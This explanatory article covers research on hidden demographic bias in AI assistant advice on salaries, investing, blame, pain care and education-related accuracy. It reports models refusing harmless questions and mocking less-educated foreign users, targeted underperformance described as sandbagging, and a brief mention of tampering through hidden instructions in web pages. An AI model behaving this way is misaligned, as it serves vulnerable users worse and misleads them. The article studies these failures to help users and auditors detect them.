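# Hidden bias in AI advice and how users and auditors can detect it

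## What is hidden bias in a language tool, and why can one conversation not reveal it?

A language tool, or assistant, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions, recommend things, draft documents or act for a person. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. Examples of language tools include chatbots such as ChatGPT, the shopping helper on a retailer's site and the coding assistant in a programmer's editor. A tool has hidden bias if it tends to give some people worse answers than others, or to steer people against their own interests, and nothing in its answers shows this. Sometimes nobody intended the bias. In other cases the company that runs the tool profits from the steering, or somebody else has interfered with the tool.

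Two hypothetical candidates with the same experience apply for the same job. Each asks an assistant what salary to request and which other terms to negotiate. Their messages are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. The assistant suggests a somewhat lower salary to the woman than to the man. Her list of priorities has remote work and parental leave near the top, while his favors stock options and help with relocation. Both answers read like sensible advice, and neither candidate sees the other's. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found this pattern on average over many thousands of requests in all four models they compared.

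A great many people can now receive such advice. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The actual number of people may be lower because, in OpenAI's own research, those with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, as Daniel Walker notes in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says its Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

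Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of sampled conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. In a 2026 survey of 2,131 adults covered by the trade publication HR Dive, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. Among those who had asked for career or pay advice, 43% thought that their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the answer. Some of them may well be right, but they could not have confirmed it from their own conversations.

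### When a tool serves someone poorly

A tool serves a user poorly if its answer is worse than the one it would give somebody else who made the same request, or worse for that user than another answer it could have given. Often both are true. If the higher salary target would have suited the woman as well as it suited the man, the tool gave her a worse answer than it gave him and a worse answer than it could have given her.

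Either can occur without the other. Suppose a travel assistant earns a commission from one hotel chain and puts that chain first for everybody. It treats all travelers the same, but they all do worse than they would with an honest list. Or suppose someone asks a medical question in a language that made up little of the model's training data. The answer may be less detailed than the one an English speaker gets and still be the best the model can produce in that language.

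A different answer can also be a better fit. A woman who has told the assistant she is pregnant may want parental leave at the top of her list. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions being a vice president of strategy at a consulting firm. The job signals high status, but it is also information about the user's work that a good adviser would take into account. So to tell whether a difference between two answers left anyone worse off, someone has to judge what would have suited each person.

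The difficult case is a user who has revealed nothing relevant except a name. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to a person who has said nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination, as economists use the term, even when the average is accurate. They reject the defense that, if women on average care more about flexible hours, advice that leans toward flexible hours will fit more of the women who ask. They add that workplaces and family duties shape those wishes, and they cite earlier research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms narrows once people consider the long-term cost in pay.

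The defense is harder to apply to the salary figure, since hardly anyone prefers to earn less for the same work. It would need another assumption, for example that employers penalize women who ask for more, which would make a lower request safer. If the tool's answer included this reasoning, the user could at least decide for herself whether to ask for less, which she can't do when she is given a lower number without explanation.

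Such a failure is hidden because the answer looks fine when read alone. The assistant has not refused or said anything offensive or plainly false. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how small the difference can be with two imagined users who ask for the same career advice. One is told "You should take the lead on visible projects," and the other is told "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities." Both users receive help, and its substance is much the same, but the second is less likely to act on it.

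Hidden bias also differs from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user. A sycophantic assistant responds to opinions the user has voiced, but the job candidates had voiced none.

### Decisions about a person and advice to a person

Much of the research on unfair algorithms concerns decisions that an institution makes about someone, such as whether to interview an applicant, grant a loan or release a prisoner. Abeliuk and colleagues call tests of such systems third-person audits, because the model judges someone other than its user. When a person asks for advice, the user is also the person affected. A model can do well on tests of one situation and badly on tests of the other. For example, it might show no bias against Black applicants when it screens résumés, but still give a Black user more hesitant career guidance.

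The two situations leave very different evidence. When a bank turns someone down, it makes a decision on a certain date, and the applicant knows about it. The bank also holds the files of everyone else who applied, so the bank, a regulator or a court can compare how it treated different groups. An employer can likewise compare the terms it has offered to men and women.

Advice leaves a transcript, which the user can usually reread and the company may keep, but the transcript contains only one side of the comparison. As Born and colleagues point out, the candidate cannot observe what an otherwise identical counterpart was told. There is also no refusal to appeal. The woman in the example asks for the lower salary and perhaps gets it, and after that the outcome looks like her own choice. If the employer later reviews its pay and finds a gap, the files will show that she asked for less, but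 not why.

However, people can ignore advice, and many have other sources of it. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of those who sought guidance mentioned that they had also gone to family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Born and colleagues measured what models recommend and say they did not measure what users do with the recommendations.

### What shapes an answer

Three parties have a hand in an assistant's answer. The developer trains the model, the operator puts it into a product, and the user relies on the product. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. What they contribute reaches the answer in roughly this order:

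1. Training. The developer has the model learn from a huge collection of text and then adjusts it, partly with people's ratings of its answers. This is where the model picks up its general associations, including any between a first name and a salary. Every user of that version of the model gets the same ones.
2. The system prompt. These are the operator's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. They might set a tone ("you are a friendly negotiation coach") or tell the model to mention a partner's course.
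3. Memory. Many assistants store facts and preferences about a user and apply them in later conversations.
4. Retrieved pages. An assistant may search the web or the operator's product catalog and hand the model what it finds. Anyone who can write on those pages has some influence over the answer.
5. The user's message. It contains the request, and usually also identity cues, meaning anything that suggests who the user is.

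The system prompt, the stored memories, the retrieved pages and the message reach the model as one long text. The model uses that text to calculate how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The user sees the message, the answer and perhaps a few links.

Identity cues need not be explicit. Abeliuk and colleagues sort them into surface markers such as names, the user's writing style or dialect, and facts the user states outright ("I go to church"). A name usually signals more than one thing. In Chile, where they ran their own tests, the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class. Memory makes these cues last longer, so something the user mentioned once can affect answers months later. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) observe in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that few people would state their sex, origin and migration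 status in a single question, but that an assistant with memory has probably collected these facts already.

Different causes of hidden bias enter at different points on this list. A disparity is a difference between groups in the average answer that chance does not explain. Unintended bias is a disparity that nobody built in on purpose and that testing failed to catch. It often begins in training and appears when a cue in the message or in memory triggers it. But an outsider who finds a disparity usually cannot tell where it began. Born and colleagues list four possible origins of their result: the training text, the later adjustment, the system prompt and the way the model picks its words. They could not distinguish among these with their method.

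The most natural place for a commercial instruction is the system prompt, but an operator can also build it into the ranking of the products that the model retrieves. The instruction usually leads to sponsored recommendations, which are suggestions that somebody pays the operator for, whether or not the user knows about the payment.

Tampering is a deliberate change to a tool, its instructions, its memory or its sources that alters its advice without the user's knowledge. It can happen at any point on the list. Someone might plant text where a developer will collect it for training, or hide an instruction in a web page that the assistant is likely to read. The tamperer may be an outsider or an employee acting without the company's approval. An operator's own paid instruction is a separate matter, even if the user knows just as little about it, because the operator normally writes the instructions.

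These causes can look identical to a user, but the remedy depends on which one is at work. If an assistant keeps recommending an expensive credit card to older customers, the model may have learned a stereotype about them, the bank may have paid for the placement, or someone may have doctored a comparison page.

### The paired test

The basic method for finding a disparity is the paired test, which involves sending the same request many times, changing only the identity cue, and comparing the answers. Abeliuk and colleagues take their version from a 2004 field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names.

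Sorokovikova and colleagues used a simple version of this test. An imaginary user applying for a specialist's job in Denver, Colorado, asked what base salary to request. The field and seniority varied between sets of questions, but within a set the only change was the opening phrase, in which the user claimed to be, for instance, female, Hispanic or a refugee. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a short self-description before each, in eight versions that combined age, gender and nationality. Everything else stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the self-description. Dialect is harder to test because the cue is the wording itself, so a tester can only make sure that both versions ask for the same thing.

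The many repetitions are necessary because a model's answers vary. It usually draws each next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, so the same person can ask the same question twice and get two different figures. Macao News and The Next Web (2025) both reported an example from the Denver research in which OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded, suggested $280,000 to a female applicant and $400,000 to a male one. The gap is large, but one pair of answers is weak evidence of bias because a reader cannot tell how far apart two answers to the same woman would have been.

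Testers deal with this randomness in several ways. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked every version of their salary question 30 times and compared the whole sets of answers. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and required a fixed answer format. Born and colleagues sent 80,000 requests in their main experiment.

In their experiment, the gap between the salaries suggested to men and to women ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers scatter), depending on the model. If the answers follow bell curves, the man would get the higher figure in about 54 of 100 pairs for the model with the smallest gap and about 65 of 100 for the one with the largest, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The scatter may include differences between occupations, in which case a pair with the same occupation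 would be somewhat more informative. A single pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, and two matching answers don't show that a tool is unbiased.

A user who tries this at home may also leave some cues about herself in place. If she changes "woman" to "man" in a question but asks it from an account that has stored her name and past conversations, she has changed only one cue.

Even when repeated, paired tests miss poor service that every user receives. A paired test compares users with one another, so if the travel assistant promotes the same hotel chain to everyone, the answers will match and the test will find nothing. To detect this, a tester has to compare the assistant's list with an independent one, or with what the same model recommends without the operator's instruction. Normally only the operator can remove that instruction.

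## Do assistants give different recommendations to women and minorities?

When people ask about pay or money, language models tend to suggest lower figures or more cautious choices to women than to men, and some tests have found similar gaps for ethnic minorities and migrants. But a large audit of pain management found no reliable disadvantage for any race or sex, and models blame men more than women when users describe their own bad behavior.

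In 2024, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko of Stanford ran an early audit, using 42 request templates to ask GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people. *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that they concluded names common among women and racial minorities led to worse advice, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method of changing only the name in a request.

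### Salary negotiations

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from the 86,000 requests that Born and colleagues sent in two experiments. They modeled the first experiment's 6,000 requests on what experienced professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The imaginary user explicitly identified as a man or a woman and was 35 or 45 years old. The job was marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The answers could take any form. The average salary target was $2,408 higher for men than for women, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

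Born and colleagues also extracted every other negotiable term from these answers. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both sexes, but less common ones were split unevenly. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

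The second experiment was stricter, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Only a first name and matching pronouns now indicated the candidate's gender. The researchers sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to name a target salary and a negotiating range, then rank 25 employment terms by importance.

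All four models set higher targets for men, by between $1,594 (Llama) and $15,915 (Claude). The average gap across the models is $5,820, but Born and colleagues advise against relying on it because it depends on how much weight each model gets. The models also gave men negotiating ranges that were $919 to $6,892 wider.

In the ranking task, the odds of remote or hybrid work being ranked higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. Among the terms ranked higher for men, stock options and relocation assistance showed the largest differences. Of the 25 terms, 10 ranked reliably higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programs showed no reliable difference. But with 80,000 requests, even very small differences become statistically reliable, so the size of the largest gaps is more informative than the number of gaps.

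To find out whether the differences followed a stereotype, the researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The correlation between these ratings and how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women was -0.71, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfectly inverse one. The more closely people linked a term with caregiving, the less importance the models tended to give it for men relative to women. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms, but even the weak end of its 95% confidence interval is -0.45.

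Born and colleagues have no data on what users went on to request, what employers offered them or what they earned later. They cite earlier research in which people's expectations before a negotiation affected its outcome, and they note that a small difference in starting salary can grow because raises are often percentages. An effect on pay is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. An employer with fixed pay bands, for instance, may offer the same salary whatever a candidate asks for. The experiment used only stereotypically white names and questions in English about US jobs, so it provides no evidence about race or other labor markets.

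Sorokovikova and colleagues covered more groups, though with older and mostly smaller models. They used three tasks:

- In a knowledge test, they told the model that it was itself, say, female or Hispanic, and had it answer multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between such personas, five showed a significant difference, and only two did after a correction for the number of comparisons.
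- In a grading task, the user had the persona, gave an answer to a question and asked whether it was right. Wherever the researchers found a significant gap, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.
- In the salary task, 111 of 400 pairs of groups received significantly different figures. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees mostly received lower ones than other migrants.

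A woman who checks her homework this way would have more of her mistakes confirmed, even though the grading result looks like favorable treatment. The knowledge test and the salary task are less directly comparable than they appear, because the persona was assigned to the model in the knowledge test and to the user in the salary task.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then compared a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee." The man received significantly higher salary figures in 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and seniority. The two users combined the traits with the highest and lowest average salaries in the earlier runs, so the comparison shows an extreme case, not what a typical user would experience.

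The $280,000 and $400,000 figures that the press reported come from just two answers by o3, which is not among the five models the paper lists for its experiments. Overall, 111 of the 400 pairs (28%) showed a difference. In the remaining 72%, 30 answers per group were not enough to show one.

### Savings, investments and shopping

In the broadest test of investment advice, *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models from five vendors requests that differed only in whether they said "man" or "woman." The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which hold company shares, or $180 less on savings of $10,000. The gap persisted across vendors and across older and newer, simpler and more complex models, so a user could not avoid it just by switching to a newer model.

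Human advisers also show bias. *Gender differences in financial advice* draws on the minutes of about 27,000 real advisory meetings. The advisers recommended funds with higher running costs to women than to men, even after the researchers allowed for risk, and gave women fewer rebates on upfront fees. Someone who switches from an assistant to a human adviser may therefore face more bias and pay more.

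Biased advice can still improve on what people do without it. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice. They sent the requests mainly to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers year after year. According to SmarterArticles, the advice would bring most people closer to what economists consider sound behavior, with larger savings buffers and wider use of diversified equity funds.

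The largest reported gaps come from India. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each request described an imaginary person by traits such as gender, age, education and employment, but gave no financial figures. GPT-4o had to advise the person and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice.

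In the requests without caste or district, GPT-4o assigned men an average of 264,700 rupees in total initial wealth and women 165,400, a gap of 60.1%. After the advice, the projected gap was 46.8%. These averages depend heavily on a few large numbers, since the model assigned 70-year-olds about fifty times as much initial wealth as 25-year-olds. The medians, which describe the person in the middle of each group, differ by only 8% before the advice and 20% after.

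These are the model's assumptions about what people have, and a user who states her own savings would replace them. The recommendations are more important. Mahajan had a second language model compare the paired answers, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of the 200 assessments they checked. Men more often received advice about investing, starting a business and professional networks, while women more often received advice about emergency funds, self-help groups and working from home. A simple keyword count showed little difference between the answers for men and women, so the answers seem to differ more in emphasis and framing than in which topics came up.

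Mahajan also compared India's official caste categories. People identified in the request as members of the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, two groups with a long history of disadvantage, had projected resources about 113,000 rupees below those of the General category. The shortfall for the Other Backward Classes was 72,600 rupees. When the request left out caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category, so the model in effect treated a user of unknown caste as relatively well off.

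When the request included the person's district, the average gender gap after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies on gender when it lacks geographic information. But age may account for much or all of the apparent improvement, because the tables show that everyone in the district set was 25 and that the largest gaps occurred among old people. For 25-year-olds, the median gap after the advice was 6.7% without the district and 15.4% with it.

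A user can reveal gender without mentioning it. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4, identifying the user only by a profession stereotypically linked with men or women. Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer's summary of this research, *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, reports that the more "feminine" professions received less risky advice in a simpler and more patronizing tone. A profession also suggests an income, and people with lower or less secure incomes may have good reason to take fewer risks, though it is harder to justify the patronizing tone this way.

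The evidence on shopping is weaker. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had GPT-4o list ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, running each request 15 times. Words such as "hair," "lotion" and "beard" distinguished the lists for Black people, "facial," "tea" and "rice" those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" those for white people. Shavers and Bluetooth speakers distinguished the lists for men, while no word significantly distinguished those for women or for Latinos. However, the request named the group and asked why its members would need each product, which encourages stereotyped answers. The study shows that the model has these associations, but not whether it would recommend different products to a shopper called Lakisha who asks for a birthday present.

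### Tone and blame

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues looked for differences in tone in career advice from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither model refused any request, and the average answer for each group was between about 145 and 156 words long. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps," with younger men than with older US-born women.

The evidence for this difference is thin, and the difference is less than one extra hedging word per answer. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few significant results would be likely by chance. They describe the findings as exploratory. Young men received the more tentative advice, which most people would not expect.

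The gaps are much larger when assistants assign blame. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,298 scenarios for *Harsher on Male?* in which the user admits to treating somebody badly and asks whether the behavior was reasonable. In one, the user runs a small apiary with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else and has told the partner to trust the user's vision. Each scenario has one version from a man and one from a woman. The researchers gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had a judge model score the answers.

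In conflicts between couples, the models put the full blame on men more often than on women, by 23 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4, the rates were about 90% for men and 68% for women. The models also gave women more sympathy and offered more possible explanations for their behavior. The direction was the same in all ten models, and almost always the same with a different judge model. Three human annotators who did not know the user's gender agreed with the judge model in roughly four out of five comparisons. In additional tests on Qwen models, neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the gap.

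The scenarios about couples, however, change the partner's gender along with the user's. The men have girlfriends and the women have boyfriends, so the models may be reacting to the partner's gender. In conflicts with coworkers or strangers, Si and colleagues changed only the user's gender, and the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points. This is the better estimate of how much the user's own gender matters, at least outside relationships.

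It isn't clear whether men or women get the worse service here. A man who asks in good faith may get a lecture when a woman would get help. But a woman who controls her partner's money may be slower to stop if the assistant talks mostly about her insecurity.

### Pain management

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in patients from ethnic minorities, so a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* The models acted as a physician, read a case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a type of strong painkiller.

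The main study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed, for example, in whether step-by-step reasoning was on. Clinicians wrote 50 of the cases, and the researchers drafted six more with the help of a language model. Each case had eight versions, covering men and women of four races, and indicated the patient's race and sex either with an explicit label or only through a name. Young and Matthews compared the other seven versions with the one about a white man.

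None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for all the tests in the study. Six passed a more lenient correction within a single configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than the white man. On the clinicians' cases, the analysis also ruled out all but small differences in pain ratings, with an upper limit of about a quarter of a point.

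The results on opioids are less conclusive. In nine of the 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered the drug. The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same white male patient, the share of answers with the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, although some of this variation may come from differences in software and prompt format.

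This is evidence against bias in the models' advice on pain, but not in their medical advice as a whole. Young and Matthews cite an earlier audit of their own in which changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, because the models' answers vary randomly. Young and Matthews also cite a benchmark on which twelve models' accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

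### Why some tasks show gaps and others do not

Nobody has tested the same models on all of these tasks while changing one feature at a time, so any explanation has to rely on comparisons between studies that differ in many respects.

One possible explanation is the form of the answer. A salary can be any number of dollars, so a slight bias can show up as a difference of $2,000. A pain rating has only 11 possible values, and the four models in Young and Matthews' smaller first study used no more than four of them. A slight bias may not be enough to turn a 7 into an 8. The format can clearly affect results. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names held up, but the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as those of the names. However, answers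 with fixed limits can also show gaps. The share of savings to invest in equity funds and a ranking of 25 terms both differed between men and women.

Missing information explains more of the pattern. The salary question by Sorokovikova and colleagues gave the model only a field, a level of seniority, a city and a year, which leaves a wide range of defensible answers. A pain case describes the patient's history, behavior and vital signs. Among the clinicians' cases, between 79% and 99% of the variation in a configuration's pain ratings came from the case itself, which left little for the patient's identity to influence. In a pilot, Young and Matthews also included the patient's own pain rating, but they removed it because the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of answers, and a copied number cannot reveal a bias. The most direct evidence is from Foltyn and Olsson. When they gave the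 models more information about the investor, the gender gap shrank but did not close.

The scenarios about bad behavior produced some of the largest gaps even though they are full of detail. Those details establish what the user did, but not how much understanding the user deserves. Si and colleagues found that the gap tended to shrink as the behavior became more serious and left less room for interpretation. The gap may depend on how far the facts in a request settle the answer rather than on how many facts it contains.

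The amount of earlier testing could also matter. The undertreatment of minority patients is a well-known problem, and the clinicians' cases have been public since 2021, so developers have had a reason and a means to look for it. Young and Matthews considered whether models are careful only when a request states the patient's race. If so, a gap should have appeared when only a name hinted at race, but none did. Still, unequal pay is also a well-known problem, and the models that Born and colleagues tested in 2026 still showed it. Without records of what developers tested and corrected, this explanation remains a guess.

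### Stereotype or better fit?

One objection to calling these gaps bias is that men and women may differ on average in what they want and in what the market offers them. Born and colleagues reject this objection mainly on ethical grounds, but some of the evidence is also relevant to whether the models' advice reflects these averages accurately.

If the salary gaps reflected the real market, the models should roughly agree on their size. But they gave gaps of $1,594 and $15,915 for the same candidates, so at least one is inaccurate. Their agreement on the direction of the gap is less informative, because either a real difference or a stereotype would produce it.

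The correlation of -0.71 doesn't settle the matter either. The 500 adults said which terms they associated with breadwinners and caregivers, not which terms they would want for themselves. Stereotypes often overlap with average preferences, so models that had learned either one could produce this correlation. A comparison with the choices of real male and female managers with the same experience would be better, but Born and colleagues did not collect that data.

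The objection is stronger for the Indian estimates. Mahajan cites higher figures for men and for the General category as one sign that the data are realistic, because they match national surveys, but also reports the same differences as bias. These claims are compatible, because an estimate can be accurate for a group and still mislead when a model applies it to one person. But the gaps in rupees alone don't show that the model made an error. When an adviser doesn't know how much a client has saved, it is sensible to ask.

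One of Mahajan's caste results may be an example of helpful personalization. More than 70% of answers to people in the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes mentioned government schemes, compared with 34% for the General category. This information is useful to those who qualify, and it displaced little other advice, since at least 96% of answers in every group still mentioned some investment or savings product. The model also projected smaller gains for Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe users, which is harder to see as helpful.

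The gap in investment advice narrowed when the model had more information, which suggests that it was partly using gender as a proxy for facts it lacked. This supports the objection as an explanation of how the gap arises. The remaining gap is harder to defend, at least if the added facts covered what a good adviser would want to know.

Preferences can't justify blaming the two users differently, because both did the same thing. Results from Si and colleagues also count against the argument that men should get a sterner answer because men who mistreat a partner are on average more dangerous. If danger justified the difference, the gap in full blame should be largest where the user has been violent, but it was about 19 percentage points for minor violence, compared with 21 for control over a partner's money and 26 for invasions of privacy.

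A model does not necessarily reproduce every inequality in the world it learned from. The undertreatment of Black patients' pain is as well documented as the pay gap between men and women, but 17 models rated Black patients' pain about the same as a white man's or slightly higher.

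## Do people who seem less educated or speak differently get worse answers?

Science questions have correct answers, so testers can count how often a model gets them wrong for different users. In a test of three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest pattern, answering far fewer science questions correctly when the user claimed to be a foreigner with little schooling. The pattern was less consistent in the other two, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models. Nonstandard grammar and foreign accents also lower accuracy, usually by a few percentage points, although one shopping assistant failed on most questions that left out the word "is."

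### Users who describe themselves

An early report of this problem is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022). They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions. The models endorsed more misconceptions when the biography described an uneducated user. The researchers called this sandbagging, meaning that a model performs below its ability. But they used models that the public could not access, and they did not report how the models performed without a biography.

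Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) addressed both gaps in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B, all of which newer models have long since replaced. The three MIT researchers presented the paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026 (MIT News, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*), so the results look more recent than they are.

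One of the researchers' invented users, Jimmy, comes from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, hunting and fixing old cars. Another, Alexei, has similar hobbies, lives in a Russian village and writes in broken English. Their educated counterparts are a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is also imperfect. The researchers put a biography before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and told the model to choose one of the listed answers. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

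On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less-educated users than in the control condition. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for these users, while GPT-4's small losses could have been due to chance.

Because Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, the researchers ran a further experiment with two pairs of biographies. Within each pair, the hobbies were the same and the wording nearly so, and only the level of education changed. One pair described an American and the other an Iranian. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

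| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points for the less-educated Iranian, but only about 4 for the less-educated American and less than 1 for the educated Iranian, so the large drop came from the combination of less education and being Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment. In another experiment with different biographies, its score on SciQ fell 2 to 3 points for less-educated users from all three countries tested.

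Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell with all four biographies, and it fell further for the educated American than for the less-educated one, which does not look like a response to low status. On TruthfulQA, Llama was more accurate with each biography than without one. But in the experiment with three countries, it lost 12 to 15 points on SciQ for less-educated users and none for educated ones. Those biographies differed in more than schooling, because the researchers had adapted the educated ones from real students' pages and generated the others. The paper's general conclusion that models underperform for vulnerable users therefore fits Claude 3 Opus more consistently than the other two models.

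### Refusals and condescension

Part of Claude's loss of accuracy came from refusals, which lower the score as wrong answers do. Averaged over both question sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. For less-educated Americans the rate was 3.0%, slightly below the control, so a low level of education alone did not raise the refusal rate. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

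Some refusals look like misplaced caution. Claude would not tell Alexei which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, although it answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography. It also declined to tell a less-educated user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead, although it answered the question for others.

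Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through Claude's refusals and judged the language condescending, patronizing or mocking in 43.7% of cases for less-educated users and less than 1% for highly educated ones. One mocking reply still gave the correct answer, identifying a bar graph, but it was written in imitation Russian English and ended "Hope this help, my friend!"

Several of these replies suggest that the model had misunderstood its role. Claude answered a question about investing as if it were Alexei, the user: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It may have taken a first-person biography followed by a bare exam question as the start of a role-play. If so, the reply is just as unhelpful to the user, but the behavior is less likely in an ordinary conversation, where the user's words and the assistant's role are easier to tell apart.

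### Later tests

In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to reproduce Perez and colleagues' result on six models, including Claude 3 Opus (*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, 2024). They hand-picked 750 questions from five reasoning test sets and put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" person before each question. Accuracy fell by about 1% on average with either biography, and the difference between the two was not significant.

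This null result does not necessarily contradict the MIT findings. Within TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less-educated users only on the 437 questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses, and Vaugrante and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA. On SciQ, GPT-4 did significantly worse with only some of the biographies. Claude's performance dropped most when the user was both foreign and less educated. Apparent education therefore probably affects answers only for some questions and some combinations of traits.

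*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a re-test on newer models. The researchers gave 15 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a user profile in the system prompt, as an assistant with memory might have. Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version, which differed in things such as wealth, family and connections. The models then took a test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels (joy). The user's background has no bearing on Kevin's feelings, and the researchers removed nine questions for which annotators thought it might matter.

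Six models were significantly more accurate with the advantaged profiles, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was 6.9 points more accurate with the disadvantaged profiles. Including any profile often affected accuracy more than the type of profile did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. These scores are based on only 33 questions, so a single answer changes the no-profile score by 3 points. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B improved by about 6 points with either kind of profile.

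Fang and colleagues also report smaller demographic biases in models that reason step by step than in the standard versions of the same models. Such reasoning is now common, so current assistants may do better, but nobody has shown this with the MIT biographies.

A correct answer can also be less useful to some users. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models explained math and science problems to imaginary Indian and American students. They wrote simpler explanations for low-income students than for high-income ones, while race, gender and caste mostly made no difference. A simpler explanation can help a struggling student, but low family income is poor evidence that a student is struggling.

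### Dialect and fluency in writing

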